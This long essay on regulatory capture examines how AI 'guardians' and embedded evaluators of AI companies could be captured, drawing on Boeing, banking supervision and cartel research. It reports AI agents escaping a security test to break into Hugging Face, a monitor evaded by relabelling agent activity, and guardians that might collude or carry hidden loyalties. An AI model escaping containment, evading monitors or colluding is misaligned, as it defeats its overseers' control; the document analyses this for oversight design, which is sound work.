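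Early in its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In its safety assessment, Boeing put the largest tail movement MCAS could command at 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees but didn't send the FAA a revised assessment. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they didn't. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

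Some of this broke the rules. In 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only employee charged. But the delegation was lawful, and so was the engineers' awkward position. A congressional investigation later revealed a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

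Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the public interest is clear, since passengers needed an aircraft that one faulty sensor couldn't crash. The FAA's approval went against that interest and served Boeing's wish for quick certification and cheap pilot training. Boeing had also lobbied for wider delegation. But a deceived regulator isn't necessarily captured, and American airlines had an exceptionally good safety record under the same system. From 2010 to 2018, accidents on their scheduled flights killed one passenger. Weak capture is probably the fairest description, with delegation making the FAA much easier to mislead.

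Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the engineers a company picks, managers may not interfere with their work, and the engineers can speak to the FAA directly.

A guardian could end up with the same kind of outdated description. It might approve an AI agent that can suspend one local election official at a time, and never learn that an update lets the agent suspend every official in a region.

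### Where overseers work next

Many overseers later take jobs in the industry they oversaw. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, especially in years when those firms were hiring, and the resulting patents were of lower quality. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join.

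But a reputation for strictness can also help a regulator get a private job. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had generally enforced the law more aggressively, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks wanted people who understood strict rules.

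These results may differ because of who does the hiring. A defence law firm can sell a feared prosecutor's skills to many clients, while a company seeking a patent or a good rating gains more directly from the examiner's leniency. AI evaluation looks closer to the patent case, because relatively few employers need people who can test the most advanced models, and the largest are the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators recruited from AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell.

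A *shared outlook* is harder to measure. James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, calls its influence cultural capture. Regulators tend to favour the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. A regulator influenced this way would sincerely believe it was being fair, so asking it whether it was biased would reveal little.

An AI guardian's governors, trainers and auditors might hope for jobs at the company it oversees, though the guardian itself wouldn't. The guardian could also adopt the company's outlook directly if most of its training material on acceptable risk came from that company.

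### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest current test of these questions is the use of *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one person from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The evaluator found that one monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity and hide it from the monitor. The evaluator needed inside knowledge to find some of the weaknesses.

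In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Even a company that hides nothing can give an overseer more material than it can read. In this case, there was so much that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

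On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Amodei also said that month that evaluators should publish without strict editorial control by the companies. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, that both companies were still seeking such control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

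Anthropic published more generous terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR researchers now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and according to Clubic, a French technology site, it encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

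OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA* (2026) sets out many of them. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, under a promise of an ongoing arrangement | Six people for four months |
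| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers, for agreed models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Material it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Access to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Approved employees whom OpenAI selects |
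| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can publicly call them excessive | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo may suggest employees to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone who isn't on the interview list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

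Apollo also faces an unusual restriction on its use of staff testimony. According to its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Some caution is reasonable because one engineer may be mistaken, but the restriction lets the company under assessment decide whether most of its employees' unrecorded knowledge can be used as evidence.

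Under OpenAI's other agreements, METR can set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour after training, and can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally. Goodfire will mostly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

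Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and often approve the members of the assessor's team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

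Giving evaluators limited access at first is a reasonable way to build trust, and Anthropic does it too. It has three tiers of access, and only METR is on the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest, where an evaluator gets a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. But an evaluator that has to earn the right to publish freely has the most reason to soften its early reports.

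A short pilot creates a similar incentive. If publishing an unwelcome finding raises the chance of losing future access by q, and the evaluator hopes for V months of that access, its expected loss is

q × V

Suppose an evaluator on a four-month pilot hopes for three more years of access, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing them by 25 percentage points. By publishing the report, the evaluator would lose an expected nine months of access, more than twice the length of the pilot. Money doesn't remove this pressure. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but only OpenAI can let it examine OpenAI's training runs.

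METR's record is some evidence that evaluators can resist pressure from the companies they depend on. It publishes its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, such as *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses whether the company explained its evidence clearly and whether that evidence supports the report's main claims. On 22 October METR also published new vulnerabilities that it and a Redwood researcher had found in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR less than a month later. However, a company may welcome a list of flaws it can fix. Embedded evaluators have not yet reported to either company that a profitable model is too dangerous to release.

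### Whose money, whose friends

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. The forum is an association of twelve research organisations. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also say AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

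Accenture, the consulting company, appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase of Accenture's evaluation work, which includes simulated attacks and tests of safeguards by Faculty, Accenture's AI subsidiary. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Claude, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a business group that planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. An unfavourable report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic says it would eventually prefer a government or a dedicated fund to pay for such work, much as Koivula and Tlaie propose.

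METR says it takes no money from the large AI companies, though it gets free access to their models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt that it is independent of Anthropic, because both have roots in the same AI safety movement. This shared background could make METR too trusting of Anthropic, or more worried about AI than most outsiders are.

Employees of AI companies can also fund evaluators personally. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. It doesn't accept money that would give a funder control over its findings. But if those employees' wealth is mostly in company shares, a report that damages the company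 could reduce their future donations.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members have close ties to the industry and to one another. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, and the chief executive of another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in the forum's standard for evaluators. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard does not address evaluators' fear of losing future access.

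Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations captured. He has shown how companies could influence the evaluators, but not that the evaluators' findings have shifted in the companies' favour, which Carpenter and Moss's test requires. The lack of a rule on job offers still deserves attention, because the patent study found that examiners were lenient towards firms likely to hire them, as well as firms that did.

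### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In his account, reproduced in the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

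Balesni believed OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter to the company's oversight bodies said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

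Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can be sincerely worried about safety and also share too much. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. An engineer who knows that Korbak worked closely with METR, but not which rule he broke, has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. If OpenAI had told the three in writing which rule it found they had broken and how, they could have published the finding, and colleagues who followed the rule would have had less to fear.

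Charnock and colleagues value access to staff partly because evaluators can compare what employees say with the official account, but they warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators can't see. If its staff feared the evaluators, a company could honour every term of its access agreement and still receive few unwelcome findings.

### How much of the testing is independent?

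Most published safety testing doesn't involve outsiders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, and traced every evaluation they cited to whoever ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

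Different developers repeatedly used the same outside evaluators, some of which had funding from a developer whose models they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than if funders had been matched with evaluators by chance.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more outside testing, or more company money, than it found. Counting evaluations also gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a month-long investigation. Concentrated funding doesn't prove bias. One foundation with no AI investments could be a safer funder than ten wealthy shareholders in AI companies, although many evaluators would suffer at once if it collapsed or changed its mind.

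*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similarly thin system, in which a few specialised groups mostly test what models can do and only a few developers voluntarily take part. It proposes that auditors instead examine every leading developer as a whole organisation, including its security and governance.

### What the law asks of a company

In late September, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord lets each company choose its own evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so agreements much narrower than Altman's promise may be enough to satisfy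 the accord.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the bill's safety requirements. But "retain" means the developer hires the auditor, and so presumably chooses and pays it too.

California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Developers could have picked which body to apply to, which would have given those bodies a reason to be lenient. Another California bill, AB 1405, as it stood in 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors and left companies to hire from it. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but it doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

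Unlike the experiment in Gujarat, none of these measures assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool. They also do little to settle the disputes that the embedded evaluators have faced, such as which employees an auditor may question and who decides what counts as a trade secret.

### Terms for a guardian's charter

A guardian could refuse to approve an action, which would give it one advantage over METR and Apollo. Its charter could require it to withhold approval when records are incomplete. The minister who wanted to dismiss the electoral commission would then have to provide the whole file. But an outgoing official could also use the rule to stall a lawful handover by withholding papers, so a court would need the power to order their release within days. If the official still refused, the guardian could decide without the papers.

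The guardian should receive data directly from the systems that record it and choose its own samples. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer who refuses a request give a specific reason. For a guardian, someone other than the company should judge that reason, because almost anything inside an AI company could count as intellectual property. The usual objection to sharing trade secrets would also be weaker, because a guardian running on a sealed machine can't take a job with a rival, though secrets could still leak through its operator or its published reasons.

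Publication should follow a fixed timetable. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, and they want the evaluator to control the text and state whether redactions affect its conclusions. A guardian's charter could list the permitted grounds for redaction and have an outside reviewer apply them. It could also require the guardian to file the full text with a court, so that someone could later check whether a redaction had protected a secret or only spared the company embarrassment.

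Employees should be able to talk to the guardian in private, as Boeing's certification engineers can now talk to the FAA. The guardian could publish what they reported without a company attestation, as long as it protected their identities, marked unconfirmed claims and printed the company's reply. Before dismissing an employee who had dealt with the guardian, a company could be required to give written reasons to an independent reviewer. This would delay the dismissal of someone who really had leaked secrets, so the company could suspend that person's access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

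The company shouldn't be able to end or narrow the guardian's access on its own. The charter's rules on removing the guardian should cover cutting off its data as well as switching it off.

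## How much harder is it to capture several guardians than one?

The safeguards on selection, funding, training, removal and access would each make a guardian harder to capture, but none is secure. The case for five guardians is that a captor would have to capture three of them. This adds less protection if capturing one guardian makes it easier to capture the next.

### If the guardians failed separately

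Suppose a captor has a 10% chance of capturing any one guardian, and success with one makes no difference to the others. (The 10% is invented, as are the other probabilities and prices below.) The chance of capturing at least three of the five is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.86%

A captor would control a single guardian 10% of the time, so the panel is nearly twelve times safer.

Now add a 5% chance of one event that captures all five together, such as a hidden loyalty in a base model they share. The chance of losing the majority becomes

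0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%

and the shared event accounts for about six in every seven captures. A single guardian exposed to the same event would fall 14.5% of the time, so five guardians are now only two and a half times safer than one. Adding more guardians barely helps. With nine, and five votes needed, the chance is still 5.1%. Halving the chance of the shared event would do much more, bringing the figure for five guardians down to 3.3%.

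Honest mistakes also help the captor. If every uncaptured guardian wrongly approves a bad action 5% of the time, the chance that the action gets three approvals rises from 0.86% to 2.4%, even if no shared event affects several guardians at once.

### What a captor would buy

These calculations treat capture as bad luck, but a captor would look for the weakest point. Each lever has a price, which includes money, favours, time and the risk of getting caught, and each reaches certain guardians. If lever j costs cⱼ and reaches the guardians in the set Sⱼ, the captor wants the collection of levers with the smallest total

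Σ cⱼ, subject to |∪ Sⱼ| ≥ 3

In other words, the captor wants the cheapest combination that reaches at least three different guardians.

If a captor needs a majority of five guardians, and capturing each one separately takes 10 units of effort, capturing three takes 30. If three of them use a base model from the same supplier, and capturing that supplier takes 15, the effort needed for a majority halves. Capturing a budget office that funds all five might take only 12. The captor would then ignore the other routes, however well the charter protected them.

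A shared lever also lowers the captor's risk of exposure. Suppose each approach to an institution has a 20% chance of being exposed, and one exposure ruins the plot. A captor who must approach three institutions has a 51% chance of staying hidden, compared with 80% for a captor who needs only one.

But the budget office is less useful to a captor than the ease of capturing it suggests. It can cut a guardian's computing power, which might stop the guardian from voting or make it miss things, but it can't easily make the guardian approve the dismissal of the electoral commission. A base-model supplier might be able to do both. So blocking an action can be much easier than pushing one through.

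### Why dividing knowledge can help

The price of a lever also depends on what the party under review would pay for silence. Tirole (1985) modelled this as a three-level hierarchy in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper he published in a more formal version the next year. An owner can't see how carefully a worker works, so the owner hires a supervisor to find out and report.

In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer checks a sample of the worker's pieces for faults, and the owner wants to pay the worker less when there are many. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, and the engineer has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly do the engineer favours, both gain if the engineer hides faults and they share the worker's extra pay. In the extreme case, where the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived, the reports are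 worthless and there is no point in hiring an engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can also observe something related to quality, such as customer complaints.

Tirole thought the favours would rarely be cash, because cash is good evidence of a deal. A foreman who covers for his workers gets less trouble from them in return. A defence contractor can hire the official it used to deal with and say it did so for the official's talent. Such bargains are easier to keep in long relationships, where each side can punish the other later. Tirole suggested that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. He also asked "Who will take care of the caretakers?", recognising that adding supervisors to watch supervisors has limits.

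Giving each supervisor only part of the information may work better. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can make capture easier to prevent.

For example, suppose two inspectors might each find a fault at a company. If only one finds a fault, the company would pay 100 to hide it. If both do, hiding one fault is worth only 20, because the other will come out anyway. An inspector who saw all the evidence would know when to demand 100, so the government would have to make honesty worth about 100 to that inspector. An inspector who sees only half the evidence doesn't know whether the other inspector has found a fault. To be sure the company accepts, that inspector can ask for no more than 20, so the government can keep the inspector honest for slightly more than 20.

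The result depends on the inspector wanting to make a demand that the company will always accept, which is also a condition in Laffont and Martimort's abstract. Suppose the other inspector finds a fault half the time. An inspector willing to risk a refusal could ask for 100 and get 50 on average, so the government would have to offer about 50. Splitting the information would still help, but less. However, a company that refuses could reveal the demand, and that risk makes it more plausible that the inspector would be cautious.

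This suggests that five guardians reading the same file would gain little of this particular protection, because someone who knows what the file contains knows what all five know. The charter could instead have one guardian read court records, another the payroll, and another the AI agents' own logs. But each would then understand less of the case, and a dismissal might look ordinary in every record taken alone. In the theoretical model of *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999), dividing power between two regulators reduces what a firm gains from its private information, but also makes the regulated outcome less efficient.

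The theory is mostly about inspectors who want money or jobs. An AI system wants neither, so the theory applies more directly to the people who govern, train and host a guardian than to the guardian itself.

### Banks examined in turn

American banking is a test of what happens when two overseers share a job. State-chartered banks answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Congress wanted to spare them two examinations a year, so a 1994 law let the supervisors take turns. Most banks in the scheme have an examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small, alternating between state and federal examiners.

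The examiners give each bank a score from 1 (soundest) to 5 for its capital, loans, management and other features. The score affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. Both supervisors use the same scale and rules.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the scores that federal and state examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The examiners took turns on a set schedule, so federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble. Yet federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. State examiners were more likely to raise a score, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was largest in the scores for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

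Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made less profit under a federal supervisor. Some improved their books shortly before a federal examination, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the measured one.

State supervisors' leniency might have been harmless, or even sensible, if they knew local banks better. The economists doubted that the two supervisors were dividing the work between quick checks and thorough ones, because state supervisors reversed downgrades and were most lenient, relative to federal supervisors, when the local economy was weak. States with a wider gap between the two supervisors had more bank failures, and more banks that couldn't repay the money they had received in the 2008 rescue. A weak local economy could explain part of that pattern, since it both bankrupts banks and makes supervisors reluctant to be harsh. But the gap at an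 individual bank also predicted that bank's later distress, which a weak local economy explains less easily.

The most useful comparison for guardians is with the years before the scheme, when state and federal supervisors both oversaw the bank in every cycle. Supervision was considerably more lenient when they took turns. One reason is that some problems wait longer for action. If only the federal examiner would act on a certain problem, and federal examinations happen every two years instead of every year, the average wait rises from six months to a year.

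Agarwal and colleagues attributed the leniency mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and their shortage of money and trained staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including supervisors' hopes of getting a job at a bank. But an earlier draft of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) said capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, so the evidence on motives is less settled than that on the gap itself. A guardian could become lenient for similar reasons. If its governors depended on a region where an AI company was the largest employer, they might hesitate to halt the company's systems while unemployment was rising.

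The results also limit Tirole's argument for short relationships. Moving examiners between banks may stop friendships from forming, but if a strict overseer and a lenient one take turns, the bank avoids strict oversight during the lenient one's turn. All five guardians should therefore vote on every action that needs approval, even if the people who run them change jobs regularly.

### Choosing the softer regulator

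Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could also influence who supervised them. A bank could take a national charter, which put it under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or a state charter. A lender that specialised in mortgages could become a thrift and answer to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved to supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS already supervised Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets. The agency was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of its income. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on delayed action by the OTS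 and the FDIC, which had disagreed about how to handle the bank. Congress abolished the OTS two years later.

A bank may change its charter for ordinary reasons. State charters tend to be cheaper for small banks, and national charters suit banks that want branches in many states. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and back. But Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies in which banks sought softer supervisors by changing charter, merging or relocating. Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its supervisor was.

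Choice of this kind can make several overseers worse than one. With the 10% chance of capture used above, and no shared event, at least one of the five guardians is captured

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of the time. If a ministry needed approval from only one guardian and could choose which, it would need only that one. A single guardian with no alternative would fail 10% of the time, and a majority of five only 0.86%. The ministry should therefore have no say in which guardians review a case, and should not be able to withdraw a request from the panel and relabel it as something that a different body handles.

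### What cartels suggest

The guardians might also collude with each other, as firms have done for centuries. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts remedies for collusion into five kinds and suggests how each could apply to groups of AI agents. The table adds a possible use for each on the panel of guardians.

| Remedy | Example among people | Possible use on the panel |
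|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Take away tools from a guardian that colluded, or suspend it |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing that cartel | Protect and reward whoever first reports a plot |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen bids for suspicious patterns | Log every message between guardians and audit some at random |
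| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others unseen | Have guardians vote before they can see one another's votes |
| Governance | Agencies rotate staff to stop them adopting an industry's outlook | Keep the people who train a guardian away from those who audit it |

Sealed voting looks the easiest to adopt. It would stop the systems from seeing one another's moves, which Drexler says makes collusion harder, and the panel could still publish the votes afterwards. It wouldn't prevent all collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

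Sanctions and leniency transfer less well to AI guardians. Fines and prison deter companies and their executives, but an operator can copy a sanctioned model, change it slightly and install it under a new name. An AI system might also file false reports to collect a reward. Or it might collude without representing its actions as collusion, and then it would have nothing to confess. It would make more sense to reward and penalize the people and companies behind each guardian.

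The mapping is conceptual, and nobody has tested these remedies on a panel of guardians. Idowu and colleagues advise using different base-model providers, which is consistent with an experiment they cite by Keppo and colleagues, in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and they used more varied algorithms. Using different providers would also stop hidden traits from spreading between guardians through a shared base model.

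Collusion can be hard to tell from ordinary similarity, because two models trained on much the same text will often agree. Testers can at least measure how far guardians share weaknesses. Suppose two guardians each get 10% of 1,000 test cases wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 10 cases. If they were both wrong on 60, their mistakes would be related, perhaps because the guardians shared training data or because some cases were unusually hard.

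Using AI guardians from different companies may reduce shared mistakes less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

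### A completed panel

The drafters of a charter could fill in a table like the one below, which gives each of the five guardians a different selector, funder, trainer, host and remover.

| Guardian | Selector | Funder | Trainer | Host | Remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parliament | Endowment | Firm 1 | National archive | Constitutional court |
| B | Judicial commission | Levy fund | Firm 2 | Cloud company 1 | Parliament |
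| C | Regional assemblies | Central bank | Firm 3 | Statistics office | Audit office |
| D | Ombudsman | Parliament | University | Cloud company 2 | Human rights commission |
| E | Citizens' assembly | Charity | Research institute | Telecoms company | Civil service commission |

Parliament appears in three rows, because it selects A, can remove B and funds D. The design looks well separated if you check only the columns, since no name appears twice in any of them.

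Suppose capturing parliament takes 18 units of effort, because it requires capturing many members, and capturing any other institution takes 10. To make a guardian approve something, a captor must capture the institution that selects, trains or hosts it. To stop it from approving, the captor can also capture the institution that funds or removes it, because a guardian without computing power or a seat can't cast one of the three required approvals.

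An outsider could then block every action by capturing parliament, at a cost of 18. Pushing an action through would cost 30, because parliament can make only A approve, so the outsider would do better to capture three separate institutions. A prime minister whose party already controls parliament can block every action at no further cost and push one through for 20, since the prime minister already has A and needs two others.

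If one cell changes so that a second endowment with its own trustees funds D, parliament reaches only A and B. Blocking then costs an outsider 28 (parliament plus one other institution) and costs the prime minister 10. The cost of pushing an action through doesn't change.

The table also leaves out who makes the base models. Firm 1, Firm 3 and the research institute train A, C and E, but all three might start from the same company's base model. If capturing that company costs 15, an outsider can do anything for that amount.

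| Version of the panel | Outsider: to block / to push through | Prime minister: to block / to push through |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 18 / 30 | 0 / 20 |
| Second endowment funds D | 28 / 30 | 10 / 20 |
| Second endowment, and A, C and E share a base model | 15 / 15 | 10 / 15 |

The charter's drafters could look for other missing columns, such as who makes the chips, who supplies the records and who writes the vote-counting software. They would also have to check who has influence over the organizations named in the table. If the president appoints the heads of the audit office, the human rights commission and the civil service commission, the president may be able to get C, D and E removed without capturing anyone. A company that owns a large share of both Firm 1 and Cloud company 1 already has some influence over A and B.

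The prices are guesses, and real ones would change with circumstances. For example, a parliament with a majority of one is cheaper to capture than one where the governing party needs coalition partners. The table is therefore more useful for finding unexpected overlaps than for calculating how secure the guardians are. A charter could require the governors to publish an updated table every year and whenever one of the companies is sold.

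### What separation costs

The table's 25 cells contain 23 different institutions, which is a lot for one safeguard. Five guardians at $100 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, and endowing them all at the 4% return assumed earlier would take $12.5 billion. They could save money by sharing test cases, records or a data centre, but whoever ran the shared service would gain leverage over all five.

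Expertise may be harder to find than money. Each selector, remover and host would need people who can tell whether a model has changed and whether an alleged defect is real. If each of the 23 institutions needed ten such people, the panel would need 230 from an already small field. A small country might have only enough experts for one strong guardian or five weak ones.

If a captor has a 10% chance of capturing one strong guardian, and no shared event compromises several guardians at once, five weaker guardians are the better choice as long as the captor's chance against each is below about 25%. At 25%, the chance of capturing at least three of the five is also about 10%, so the advantage disappears. Spreading the same staff over five guardians could plausibly weaken them that much, especially if they face the same shortage of trained staff as state bank supervisors.

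Few companies can build the most advanced models, but three suppliers could be enough to prevent any one of them from controlling a majority of five guardians. With m suppliers, the busiest must serve at least 5/m guardians, rounded up. If there were two suppliers, one would serve at least three guardians, while three suppliers could serve two, two and one. If capturing a supplier still cost 15, the outsider would then have to pay 25 instead of 15, because it would need to capture one other institution as well as a supplier.

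Even three suppliers may be difficult to arrange. Each would have to hand over its weights and training data for inspection, and none could own part of another or train its model on another's output. A model with openly published weights could fill one seat, though that guardian would probably be less capable. If one supplier withdrew or two merged, the panel might have to choose between leaving a seat empty and letting one company supply a majority.

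## To whom would the guardians' governors answer?

The five guardians in the completed panel depend on 23 institutions that choose, fund, train, host or remove them. Someone trying to capture a guardian could target any of these institutions, so each needs oversight, and so do its overseers. Protecting a guardian from ministers therefore means trusting its governors instead, along with whoever can appoint or dismiss them.

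### Who guards the guards?

The Roman poet Juvenal mocked husbands who set guards over their wives, since nobody was guarding the guards. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) explained that if the first guardians may be corrupt, a second level has to watch them and a third has to watch the second, but no society has an infinite supply of guardians.

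Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too gloomy. In his definition, a society enforces a rule successfully when breaking it is less attractive than keeping it. He described several ways to achieve this without an endless chain:

- Voters can throw out elected supervisors who tolerate corrupt guards.
- Guards can form a circle, in which guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.
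- Ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their careers, as some did with a sting operation in an agency where staff passed a share of their bribes up to their supervisors.
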